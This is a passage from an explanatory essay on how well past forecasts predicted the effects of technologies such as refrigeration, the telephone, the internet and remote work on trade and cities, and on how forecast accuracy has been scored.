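| Wairarapa Daily, 1882 | High prices for mutton | Right for landowners, wrong for labourers | 15 to 20 shillings a sheep | New Zealand | None |

### Cold warehouses

Warehouses adopted mechanical refrigeration long before rail cars, which still ran on ice well into the twentieth century. Ice works badly in a warehouse because it makes the air damp as it melts, which spoils food. Craig and Holt (2012), in *The Role of Mechanical Refrigeration in Spatial and Temporal Price Dynamics*, studied how mechanically refrigerated warehouses affected the egg trade between American cities from 1880 to 1911.

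They measured how quickly the gap between two cities' prices closed after a disturbance. If dealers ship eggs to the city with the higher price, the gap closes fast. The gap's half-life is the time it takes to shrink by half.

| Route to Chicago | Half-life before | Half-life after | Gap closed within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Indianapolis, 183 miles | 0.77 months | 0.77 months | 59% throughout |
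| From Dubuque, 178 miles | 0.40 months | 0.40 months | 82% throughout |
| From St. Louis, nearly 300 miles | 0.25 months | 2.00 months | 94%, then 29% |

Dealers in St. Louis had probably been sending eggs to Chicago because the eggs would otherwise spoil. Once they had cold storage, some dealers held eggs locally to sell later at a better price. Craig and Holt conclude that cold storage reduced trade between the two cities, though they inferred this from prices, not shipment counts. Refrigerated rail cars and refrigerated warehouses could therefore have opposite effects on trade, which a forecast about refrigeration in general would have missed.

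Shoppers distrusted cold-storage warehouses. Freidberg's *The Triumph of the Egg* describes how, before the First World War, women's groups in Philadelphia, New York, Chicago and Boston campaigned against dealers they believed were cornering the egg market and selling refrigerated eggs at "strictly fresh" prices. Storage raises prices when eggs are plentiful, but it lowers them when eggs are scarce.

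Craig and Holt report a 2004 estimate by Craig, Goodwin and Grennes that the adoption of refrigeration in the late nineteenth century raised American national income by 1.26%. We can infer little about where food was grown from this modest gain, because a technology can move an entire industry to another country while adding about 1% to income at home.

### The refrigerator and the weekly shop

The last links in the chain are the home refrigerator and the weekly drive to a supermarket. Refrigerators let families save leftovers and buy perishable food in larger quantities (Smith 2004, *Refrigerators*). But a refrigerator alone doesn't make a weekly shop practical. Suppose a family of four gets through four pounds of food and drink each a day, or 112 pounds a week. A shopper on foot who can carry 20 pounds has to make about six trips. With a car, one trip is enough, which gives a shop with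 a large car park an advantage over the corner grocer.

Refrigerator sellers don't seem to have emphasised any of this. *Cultures on Ice* (2023) describes *Electric Refrigerator Menus and Recipes*, an early General Electric cookbook, as presenting the refrigerator mainly as an elaborate machine for making desserts. Alice Bradley, who wrote the cookbook, did answer the question "Why a refrigerator?" by saying that milk and butter were unsafe without one for most of the year. She also suggested frozen chicken broth and clam juice for invalids.

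Mort planned to sell Sydney cheap milk from distant pastures, cleaned fish, and butter and eggs bought when prices were low. Under his plan, dealers would keep the food cold and customers would go on buying small amounts. Watkins's experts in 1900 were even further from what happened, since they expected central kitchens to send out finished meals.

### Did money at stake make the difference?

Forecasters did better on trade than on kitchens, possibly because exporters had money at stake and had already done the sums. Mort's case supports this. He had spent a fortune by the time he gave his speech, and his freight estimate was more accurate than one a newspaper published seven years later, after a successful voyage. The butchers and railways also had money at stake, and they were right about what dressed beef would cost them.

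But General Electric had money at stake too, and its cookbook was about desserts. The cookbook was advertising, so it may not show everything the company expected. Still, sellers have an incentive to forecast only the effects they will be paid for, and General Electric could sell refrigerators without working out what would happen to the corner grocer.

Exporters also had an easier problem. Mort could look up the price of mutton in Sydney and London, subtract the cost of freight, and see whether a trade would pay. Forecasters had no similar price gap from which to predict the supermarket, which depended on millions of households buying both refrigerators and cars, and on retailers building for them. Even in the meat trade, forecasters did much worse when they went beyond this calculation. The Evening Star was right about the exports but wrong about the migrants, and Mort did not mention land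 prices or wages in his speech.

The colonial newspapers also deserve less credit than their record suggests. Their readers owned land and wanted the colony to grow, so editors had reason to predict growth whatever happened, and in 1882 they were writing after the *Dunedin*'s cargo had sold well. Forecasts about New Zealand mutton are also easier to find than forecasts about American kitchens because an archive has put the newspapers online.

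By the time refrigerators spread in China, their effects were easy to forecast because they had already spread in the United States. The economics site Econlife drew on that experience and expected Chinese families to stop shopping for food every day, waste more of it and use more electricity.

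## Why did telephones and the internet not empty the cities?

Telephones and the internet let people work farther apart, but they also made it more valuable for some people to work close together. The telephone, for example, helped produce both the office tower and the suburb. Forecasters have tended to see only one of these effects, usually that people can spread out. Even when working from home spread suddenly in 2020, the people who moved because of it mostly went to the suburbs of the cities where they already had jobs.

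### Pool's study of telephone forecasts

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, made the most thorough check of what people had expected from the telephone. He and his team searched for forecasts made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War, sorted them by subject and compared them with what had happened by 1976. They published their first results in *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977) and a fuller account in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). The study includes failed forecasts as well as successful ones, so it suffers less from hindsight than a list of famous successes would, but it covers only printed forecasts.

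In an undated article, Graham Rayman lists forecasts about the telephone, including that it would end letter-writing, erase regional accents and spread germs along the wires. H. G. Wells thought it would reduce traffic jams. By 1902 some writers on cities credited the telephone with making skyscrapers possible, while others argued that it made a central location less important.

Pool found that the people who had to build and sell telephone systems made the best forecasts. In 1878, when most telephones ran on a private wire between two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors that cables would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and that lines would later join the cities. Bell understood the equipment and had to work out who would pay for it, much as Thomas Mort had done with frozen meat. But his letter described the system and who would use it, which gives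 little help in predicting where people will live.

The argument that telephones made skyscrapers practical was mostly about lifts. John J. Carty, a senior Bell engineer, asked how much room an office tower would have left for offices if messengers had to carry every message in and out. Herbert Casson's *The History of the Telephone* (1910) reports that guests and staff at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York made 500,000 calls a year, or about 1,370 a day. If a messenger had taken each message out and brought back the answer, the lifts and lobby would have had to handle nearly two extra trips a minute, day and night. A busy office tower would have needed many more trips.

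The telephone could also help suburbs grow, because a family could live on the edge of town and still reach the doctor, and a manager could run a factory without working beside it. *The Story In The Telephone*, an early article praising the industry, credited telephones both with tall apartment houses in the city and with turning "waste places" in the suburbs into desirable homes. Casson wrote that nobody had yet examined whether the telephone did more to concentrate people or to scatter them.

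Pool argued that the telephone both spread cities out and concentrated them. The geographer Jean Gottmann explained that the telephone freed offices from having to be next to the factories or warehouses they ran, so they could gather near each other. *Centripetal City*, an essay in Cabinet magazine, adds that downtowns could become so dense only because homes and factories had moved out to make room.

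This evidence doesn't prove how much the telephone mattered, because steel frames and electric lifts arrived in the same decades and streetcars were already taking families to the suburbs. Nobody seems to have found a natural experiment for the telephone as good as the 1947 highway plan was for roads. Claude Fischer of the University of California studied American telephone use up to the mid-twentieth century and was sceptical of all the large claims about its effects. According to Rayman, he concluded in 1992 that Americans had used the telephone to "more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life".

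### Forecasts that distance would stop mattering

In 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler argued in *The Third Wave* that computers would move much white-collar work into the home, which he called the "electronic cottage". He suggested that within his readers' lifetimes the biggest factories and office towers might stand half empty or become warehouses and housing. For forty years his forecast looked wrong. According to the census, 2.3% of American workers worked mainly at home in 1980 and 3.3% in 2000. Office work moved mostly to other offices, and the suburban share of office space rose from 25% in 1970 to 57% by the mid-1990s.

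Forecasts about the internet were bolder. *Technology and Cities* (Moss 1998) quotes the writer George Gilder, who said in 1995 that "we are headed for the death of cities" and called them "leftover baggage from the industrial era". The economists Peter Gordon and Harry Richardson argued in 1997 that "proximity is becoming redundant". One contributor to Elon University's collection of internet predictions wanted houses and forests in place of skyscrapers and highways. Pool also leaned toward this view late in life. *What Next?* (Etheredge 1997) reports that Pool counted megacities among the "unnatural" institutions he expected new communications to change.

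Moss objected that these forecasts relied on three untested assumptions: that people exchange every kind of information more efficiently electronically, that they place little value on being around others at work, and that their surroundings don't affect how well they do their jobs. As counterexamples, he cited the firms that made the technology, which had clustered in places such as Silicon Valley, Seattle and Boston. Microsoft expected its staff to come to its campus every day, even though they were thoroughly connected electronically.

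In *The Death of Distance* (1997), the journalist Frances Cairncross predicted that the cost of a call would stop depending on distance, which happened. People often cite the book as another forecast that cities would empty, but its predictions were milder. She expected companies to put screen-based work wherever they found the best mix of skill and price, including in poorer countries. This was a good forecast for call centres and software, and India's technology and outsourcing industry now employs more than five million people. She also thought cities would become centres of entertainment and culture more than of office work, but until 2020 they became centres of both. The best-paid screen work, such as finance in New York and software around San Francisco, stayed in some of the most expensive places in the world.

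### How calls can lead to more meetings

In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, Gaspar and Glaeser (1996) explained why better communication need not weaken cities. In their model, people choose how many contacts to have and whether to deal with each one electronically or in person. Cities are useful because they make it easier to meet in person. When electronic communication improves, some relationships move from meetings to the telephone or email, but people also make more contacts, and some of those lead to meetings.

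Suppose a lawyer has 10 active contacts and meets six of them, or 60%. Email then replaces some of those meetings, and the share she meets falls to 40%. If she still has 10 contacts, she now meets four. If email also lets her keep up with 18 contacts, she meets about seven and has more reason than before to rent an office downtown. She meets more people than before if her contacts rise above 15. In the 18-contact case, a forecaster who looked only at the falling share would wrongly predict less demand for downtown offices.

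Gaspar and Glaeser concluded from their data that telecommunications may complement cities, or at least don't strongly substitute for them. They pointed to fifteen years of growth in business travel while information technology was spreading. Moss adds that the number of American conventions rose 11% between 1992 and 1995. This evidence is fairly weak, because business travel would probably have grown anyway as incomes rose and airlines cut fares after deregulation. More travel also doesn't necessarily help big cities. Orlando and Las Vegas were also winning conventions, and those don't give people a reason to work in Manhattan.

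The Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* offers slightly better evidence, though it calls its findings somewhat contradictory. In 1997, email use was most common in the largest cities, even after controlling for education. If email had mainly replaced the contacts people make in cities, people with few others nearby should have had the most use for it. But large cities also got good connections first, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

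Earlier technologies sometimes had the same effect. People expected railways to replace horses, but passengers and freight still had to get to the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. The same essay argues that for about two hundred years, observers have wrongly expected better communication to reduce travel.

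### Why New York and Detroit diverged

Cheaper communication may have helped some cities and hurt others. Of the twenty American cities with more than 450,000 people in 1950, all but Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle had lost population by 1980. Several of the older ones then recovered, including New York and Boston, while Detroit and Cleveland did not. *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* (Glaeser and Ponzetto, 2010) offers a model in which the same technology causes both outcomes.

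In the model, people can invent new products, manufacture them, or work in a traditional sector such as farming. Inventors learn from one another and need little land, so they locate in the city. Farmers need a lot of land and lose little by being far away. Manufacturers are in between, and some locate in each place. When communication gets cheaper, two things happen:

1. Manufacturers no longer need to be close to the people who direct them, so they move to cheaper land. The city loses factory income, and its property values fall.
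2. Inventors can have their products made more cheaply, so inventing pays better. More people take it up, and they do so in the city.

While some factories remain in the city, better communication lowers property values by making it easier for them to leave. Once they have all left, better communication only increases the rewards for inventors, and property values rise. A forecaster who extended the trend of the 1970s would therefore have been wrong about New York's next twenty years, even if the technology kept improving in the same way.

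The figures fit this account. In 1977 the average worker in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, earned slightly more than the average worker in Manhattan. By 2002 the average Wayne County worker earned less than 60% as much. Manufacturing fell from 55% of Wayne County's payroll to 20% over the same period. Finance and insurance rose from about 23% of Manhattan's payroll to 39.5%, even though the 1977 figure includes real estate and the 2002 figure does not.

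Glaeser and Ponzetto call their evidence suggestive, and they built their model to explain a divergence that had already happened. Detroit also had troubles that cheaper telephone calls don't explain, such as Japanese competition and the flight of white residents. Still, the mechanism is visible in individual firms. Moss describes NationsBank, which closed or sold more than 200 branches in 1996 as customers moved to telephones and cash machines, while its home city of Charlotte grew into the country's third-largest banking centre.

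### The 1995 report to Congress

The most careful forecast of the period was *The Technological Reshaping of Metropolitan America* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment. The office advised Congress on technology until Congress closed it, in the same month the report came out. It examined the economy industry by industry to see which work still needed people to be close together, and forecast changes over the next 10 to 20 years.

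They expected metropolitan areas to spread out, with the strongest growth in the outer suburbs and in mid-sized, cheaper cities. They rejected the popular idea that the internet would revive the countryside, because routine work that could move to a small town could also move abroad or be automated. Companies were also using computers to close small-town offices and serve those customers from one large metropolitan office. They expected downtowns to specialise in skilled work, and the rest of the central cities and their inner suburbs to be the weakest part of the metropolitan economy for at least two decades.

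These forecasters were mostly right about the suburbs and the countryside. The population of American counties outside metropolitan areas fell by about 0.6% between 2010 and 2020, though it has grown slowly since. Their record on central cities is mixed. Detroit's population fell from just over a million in 1990 to about 640,000 in 2020, but New York's grew from 7.3 million to 8.8 million. Much of New York's growth was in Brooklyn and Queens, outside the main business district, where they had expected weakness.

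The telecommuting forecasts that the office collected were too high. The Department of Transportation had counted two million telecommuters in 1992 and forecast 7.5 to 15 million by 2002, each working remotely three or four days a week. It expected half of them to use neighbourhood "telework centers". Jack Nilles had forecast 12 to 25 million. The 2000 census counted only about 4.2 million people who worked mainly at home, including farmers and other self-employed people, and telework centres never became common.

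The office's own reasoning about telecommuters was better than these numbers. It said that people who worked from home part of the time would have to stay within commuting distance, although some might accept a long trip, while people who worked from home all the time could live almost anywhere. Most of the experts it consulted expected full-time home working to remain rare, so the office expected no large move to the countryside. This conditional forecast was not properly tested for 25 years.

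### The test of 2020

In 2019 Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid workdays. The share passed 60% in the spring of 2020, and by mid-2023 it had settled at about 28%, according to the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. It was still a little over 25% in 2025.

About 27 million Americans moved house for any reason in the year to March 2021. That was 8.4% of the population, the lowest rate since the Census Bureau began counting in the 1940s. Some people had expected the big cities to collapse. In August 2020 the writer and investor James Altucher published an essay declaring New York "dead forever" because home internet connections were now fast enough for video meetings. That autumn the freelancing company Upwork estimated from a survey that 14 to 23 million Americans planned to move because of remote work.

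Economists with spatial models did better. Matthew Delventhal, Eunjee Kwon and Andrii Parkhomenko simulated a permanent rise in home working in Los Angeles. In the simulation, residents moved to the edge of the city, jobs moved towards the centre, and property prices fell in the centre and rose at the edge. The economists were right about where residents would go and how relative prices would change. Average prices fell in the simulation, but American house prices rose about 24% in the two years to late 2021. John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland attribute over half of that rise to remote work, because people who work at home want more space there. One city's property market, including offices, isn't directly comparable with the national housing market, but someone deciding whether to build houses in 2020 needed to know about the extra demand for space.

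Arjun Ramani and Bloom found from postal and property data that households and businesses left the centres of large American cities mainly for the surrounding suburbs. They called this the "donut effect", and found little movement from large cities to small ones. Most people who could work from home still went to the office about three days a week, as the Office of Technology Assessment had expected of telecommuters.

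The geometry that Wells used shows why those office days matter. Suppose a worker drives half an hour each way at 30 miles an hour, five days a week, which makes five hours of commuting. If she is willing to spend the same five hours a week when she goes in less often, she can live farther away:

| Days in the office each week | Time each way | Distance from work | Land within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
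| 5 | 30 minutes | 15 miles | 707 square miles |
| 3 | 50 minutes | 25 miles | 1,963 square miles |
| 2 | 75 minutes | 37.5 miles | 4,418 square miles |

Going from five office days to three nearly triples the land she can choose from, but all of it is still around the same city. With no office days, she no longer has to live near it. The last row is probably too generous, because few people will put up with a 75-minute drive even twice a week.

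### Offices, rents and migration since then

Offices have recovered least from the pandemic. Kastle Systems, which counts entry-card swipes in ten large cities, put attendance in 2025 at a little over half its pre-pandemic level, which roughly matches the half-empty towers Toffler wrote about forty years earlier. Placer.ai, which tracks mobile phones, put office visits in July 2025 only about 22% below July 2019. The two companies cover different buildings, and the true national figure is probably somewhere between theirs.

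Firms have given up much less space than those figures might suggest. Moody's put the national office vacancy rate at just over 20% in 2025, up from about 17% at the end of 2019. San Francisco's rate was much higher, at roughly a third. Leases run for years, and staff who come in on the same three days need nearly as many desks as before. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected small savings for similar reasons.

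Apartment rents, by contrast, have recovered. The median rent on new Manhattan leases fell from about $3,500 just before the pandemic to under $3,000 in late 2020, then reached a record $4,700 in July 2025, according to the estate agents Douglas Elliman. Inflation explains part of the rise, but rents would hardly have risen this much if people were abandoning the city. New York's population fell after the 2020 census, then began to grow again. The Census Bureau estimated in 2025 that the city had gained about 87,000 people in the year to July 2024, reaching 8.48 million, still about 300,000 below its 2020 count.

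Movement between regions increased for a while. Florida gained more than 300,000 people from other states in the year to July 2022, but only about 23,000 in the year to July 2025. Americans had been moving to Florida for a century before video calls, so remote work probably brought forward some moves that would have happened anyway.

### Getting the sign right

Forecasters usually identified a real mechanism. Their mistake was to treat it as the only one. This is how the main forecasts of dispersal come out on the scale used for earlier ones:

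| Forecast | Mechanism | Direction | Size | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toffler, 1980 | Computers let office staff work at home | Wrong until 2020, then right | Towers half empty; close, by one measure | Cities generally | Within readers' lifetimes |
| Gilder, 1995 | Personal computers remove the need for cities | Wrong | "Death" | Everywhere | None |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Firms need to be near each other less; part-time telework keeps workers close | Right for suburbs and countryside, mixed for central cities | None of its own | Outer suburbs and mid-sized cities; mostly right | 10 to 20 years |
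| Cairncross, 1997 | Cheap calls let screen work go anywhere | Right for routine work, wrong for the best-paid | None | Poorer countries; right | None |

When two large effects oppose each other, a modest error in estimating either can reverse the forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects better communication to drive away 6% of a city's jobs and attract new ones equal to 5%, for a net loss of 1%. If only 4.8% of jobs leave and the gain is as forecast, the city instead grows by 0.2%. Overestimating the loss by a quarter would be a very good result for most social forecasts, but here it would lead people to prepare for decline.

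Whether a technology raises or lowers a city's population also depends on the area measured. Remote work moved people from city centres to the suburbs, while the population of metropolitan areas as a whole changed much less. In 2020, the answer to "Will it empty the cities?" therefore depended on which area counted as the city, and the most useful thing to forecast was probably how many days a week employers would want staff in the office.

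## How accurate have forecasts of technology's effects been?

In most of the large collections that researchers have scored, fewer than half of the long-range forecasts about technology came true. In the largest collection, forecasts of a technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. Individual forecasts, such as Wells's about cities or Pinchot's about electricity, can't be used to estimate a success rate because historians choose them knowing how they turned out.

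### American predictions, 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' published predictions with what had happened since. The sample contained 1,556 predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980). Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

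Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The difference was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still be modest. If the sample were split evenly between the two kinds of prediction, and about half of each came true, a gap of five percentage points would be statistically significant. The result is good evidence that effects are harder to forecast, but weak evidence of how much harder.

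Wise found that general technical knowledge helped slightly at best, and that knowledge of the particular field didn't help at all. Armstrong reports that the same study found people with experience in the field did slightly better. Either way, the advantage was too small to guide a choice between two experts. Armstrong concluded that a little expertise is useful but more adds almost nothing, so clients should hire the cheapest expert.

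This seems to conflict with Pool's finding that the people who built and sold telephone systems forecast them best. But Bell was describing something his own company intended to build, and most experts who forecast a technology's effects don't have that kind of control over the outcome.

Armstrong argues that experts have a poor record because people look for evidence that they are right. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Only about a quarter found it, because most people settled on a rule such as "add two" and then tried only sets that fitted it. Someone who has noticed that telephones let people live farther apart can likewise collect examples of this and never look for cases where telephones brought offices together.

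### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

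About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, and no other field did better than about half. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a summary of the study with the same title, lists nine fields. The two closest to how people live and what they build are "infrastructure and transportation" and "lifestyle". If all nine fields had the same number of forecasts, the eight fields other than computing and communication would have averaged about 41% right.

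Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had long trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend them. That is probably most of the explanation, but chip makers also turned the trend into a target. By the 1990s the industry was publishing roadmaps based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and companies raced to beat them. Forecasts of cheap computing therefore partly described a plan that thousands of engineers were carrying out. There was no similar effort behind human hibernation, which was among the worst-rated forecasts.

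The list provides little evidence about indirect effects, because nearly every item is an invention or its adoption. One of the best-rated items, "pervasive business use of computers", was correct but did not cover whether the people using those computers would work downtown, in a suburb or at home. Forecasters were still getting that wrong in the 1990s, when businesses already used computers widely.

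Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the main list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, checked this against a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which the book calls "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17% and 83%. Each innovation on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance, but fewer than half came true.

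Kahn and Wiener wrote that their 1967 book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, which makes it harder to judge them by how many of their forecasts came true. Their 45% hit rate may even have been good, but nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether an ordinary engineer would have done as well.

### Forecasts by governments and think tanks

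*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that about a third succeeded. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including UN population projections, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time it covered, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late.

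| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Forecasts about population were the most accurate, though their lead over forecasts about technology is small enough to be chance. Populations change slowly, and most of the adults of 2000 were already alive when forecasters wrote in the 1970s. Where people will live is harder to forecast. In a 1969 UN report on urban and rural population, 17 of 40 forecasts were right.

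Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert judgement. Nearly all the judgement-based forecasts came from a single 1964 study, so their low success rate may reflect that study more than expert judgement in general.

Forecasts of more than twenty years had a success rate of 37%, and forecasts of ten years had a rate of 34%. These rates don't show that the distant future is as easy to forecast as the near future, because the allowed margin of error grows with the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine.

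Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing, but expert judgement scored only 17%. The test found no proof that experts did worse than guessing, which doesn't show that they did better. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the study through Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote in his review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find its random-guess comparison convincing.

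The study also excluded every forecast of the form "Because of X, Y will happen", on the grounds that nobody can verify it. There were few of these, so excluding them hardly changes the rates. But forecasts of indirect effects have this form. For example, the study would count a forecast that Arizona would grow, but not a forecast that Arizona would grow because of air conditioning.

Scoring only whether the effect happened has its own problem, because an effect can happen without the technology. Suppose 100 forecasters each predict that a new technology will cause some social change:

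- In 45 cases the technology arrives, and in 80% of those the change follows. That gives 36 hits.
- In the other 55 cases the technology fails, but the change happens anyway 20% of the time. That gives another 11 hits.

The forecasters get a score of 47%, and nearly a quarter of their hits have nothing to do with the technology.

### How much depends on the judge

Many forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". It was unclear whether several of the population forecasts Mullins checked were for a city or its whole metropolitan area. The same ambiguity made it hard to tell whether remote work had emptied the cities.

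The rules also excluded forecasts containing the word "may", since these allow either outcome. The 1937 committee's sentence about air conditioning and southern cities would therefore not have counted as a forecast.

Whether even a precise forecast counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. A 1980 report said that the world's population would grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. It grew by about 50%, to about 6.1 billion. A strict judge would mark the forecast wrong, but it passes under the 30% rule because the population reached 6.35 billion around 2003. Someone planning food supplies would care more that the forecast was only about 4% too high, which a score of right or wrong doesn't show.

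Under Albright's averaging method, a single dissenting expert could make a forecast fail. If seven of the eight experts graded a forecast 2, meaning that it had materialised, and the eighth graded it 3, for "not yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Because the judges disagreed a good deal, a simple majority vote might have given a success rate above 45%.

Accuracy scores can depend heavily on who does the grading. People working from the same list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil have put his accuracy at 86% and at 7%. The stricter grader also gave about 3% to the first part of the physicist Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997), 10% to the business writer Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998), and about 50% to Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google. Yegge's higher score is weak evidence that expertise helps, because the grader picked him from memory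 as someone who had often been right, but took the futurists from an encyclopedia's list.

A lenient judge can raise a score as much as a strict one can lower it. Crabtree's figure of 80% for Wells, reported in The Wilson Quarterly, included predictions that were only partly right.

Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by three science fiction writers and found that Isaac Asimov got about half of his right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using Arb's scale. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Independent graders would probably agree less often, because Spicer had adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's. An earlier model was also inconsistent in counting predictions,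 finding from 6 to 17 in the same article on different runs.

Two careful judges could disagree about whether one of Asimov's forecasts came true. In 1964 he predicted "a worldwide propaganda drive in favor of birth control" by 2014. Scientific American counts this as a miss because opposition to contraception remains strong. But it could equally well count as a hit, because China, India and many other countries ran such campaigns for decades.

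### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts are also hard to judge when people act on them. Governments ran the birth control campaigns partly because demographers had warned of overpopulation. Where the campaigns slowed population growth, they made the warnings less accurate, though the demographers may have been right about what would have happened without the campaigns.

Forecasters' accuracy scores can fall a good deal when governments act on their warnings and prevent the harm. Suppose 100 warnings would each have had an 80% chance of coming true if everyone had ignored them. Governments act on half of them and prevent three-quarters of the harms that would otherwise have followed. About 40 of the 50 ignored warnings come true, along with about 10 of the other 50. The forecasters score 50%, although with the same understanding of the problem they would have scored 80% if no one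 had acted.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Robert Moses built many of the highways proposed in the Regional Plan of New York, which let people settle where the planners had expected them to.

Kahn and Wiener thought the best reason to make a forecast was that it could change policy. They wrote that if detailed prediction were possible, governments could reliably change the future through their current actions. They doubted that this worked more than five or ten years ahead, because the uncertainties were usually too large.

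### Why effects are harder than inventions

To forecast an indirect effect, someone has to be right about the technology, who will adopt it and what those people will do next. William Ogburn, who directed the 1937 report, later forecast that some families would be smaller because of the cost of owning an aircraft. He based this on the fact that some couples had put off having a child to buy a car. Caslon Analytics, a website on digital technology, quotes the passage with some amusement. His reasoning about family budgets was not absurd, but very few families bought aircraft, so the effect had no chance to occur.

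The 33% chance for a chain of five claims, each with an 80% chance, is right only if each 80% already assumes that the earlier claims have come true. If a forecaster considers each claim separately and gives each one 80%, the answer depends on whether the claims tend to hold or fail together:

| How the five claims are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| Each fails in different circumstances, so one always fails | 0% |
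| They are independent | 33% |
| They partly depend on the same conditions | 44% |
| They all hold or all fail together | 80% |

The 44% figure assumes the economy is equally likely to do well or badly. Each claim has a 95% chance of being true if the economy does well and a 65% chance if it does badly, so the average is still 80%. The chance that all five are true is then half of 0.95⁵ plus half of 0.65⁵, or about 44%.

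The claims about air conditioning are probably positively correlated, because rising incomes help families cool their houses and help cities pay for new power lines. A forecaster who multiplied the claims' probabilities as if they were independent would somewhat underestimate the chance that all of them are true.

The forecast of village factories required both that power lines reach the villages and that manufacturers choose to build there. The first made the second less likely, because the more completely power lines reached the villages, the less reason manufacturers had to choose one place over another. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the two events would have made the forecast seem more likely to come true than it was.

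Errors in estimating size also build up along the chain. If a forecaster's estimate at each of five links is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the final estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5, since independent errors partly cancel. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, the factor is 7.6. This may be one reason forecasters who got the direction of an effect right so seldom estimated its size.

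### Missing inventions and missing laws

Some of a technology's effects depend on inventions that don't exist yet. The Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that new technologies usually arrive in a primitive state and that their success may depend on complementary inventions. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* summarises his examples, including the telephone, the transistor, the computer and the gas turbine. In each case, leading scientists and businesspeople failed to foresee the later uses or the size of the market. Rosenberg also described how lawyers at Bell Labs hesitated to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephones. The laser became central to telephone networks once engineers had good optical fibre to carry its light.

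People may also have underestimated some inventions because the inventors were working on narrow problems, according to Rosenberg, whose views were reported by Stanford University News Service. The steam engine, for example, started as a pump for flooded mines. Rosenberg added that the telephone had existed for more than a century before fax machines, voice mail and conference calls greatly improved it.

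Failing to foresee an invention causes more error in a forecast of a technology's effects than in a forecast of the technology itself, because the effects also depend on inventions in other fields. Electric motors already worked in the 1890s, but someone forecasting their effect on productivity had to foresee the work of architects and managers as well as electrical engineers.

Forecasts often miss laws and public decisions. Asimov expected large solar power stations in the desert by 2014, and Scientific American attributes their slow arrival to economic and political obstacles rather than technical ones. Federal mortgage rules and London's green belt came decades after the first cars, and knowledge of engines would not have been enough to predict them.

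### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem for governments, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British Royal Commission of the 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car.

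American highways are a good example of the dilemma. In 1950 hardly any of the interstates existed, and Congress could easily have redrawn their routes through cities. Baum-Snow did not publish his evidence of their effects on central cities until 2007, when whole metropolitan areas had grown up around the roads.

The dilemma is a tendency and has exceptions. People sometimes foresee a technology's effects early. American butchers knew by 1887 what dressed beef would do to them, and the committee of 1937 saw that the cotton picker could send southern workers to northern cities. Societies can also sometimes give up a technology they have come to depend on. Governments removed lead from petrol after decades of dependence on it, although this took a long time.

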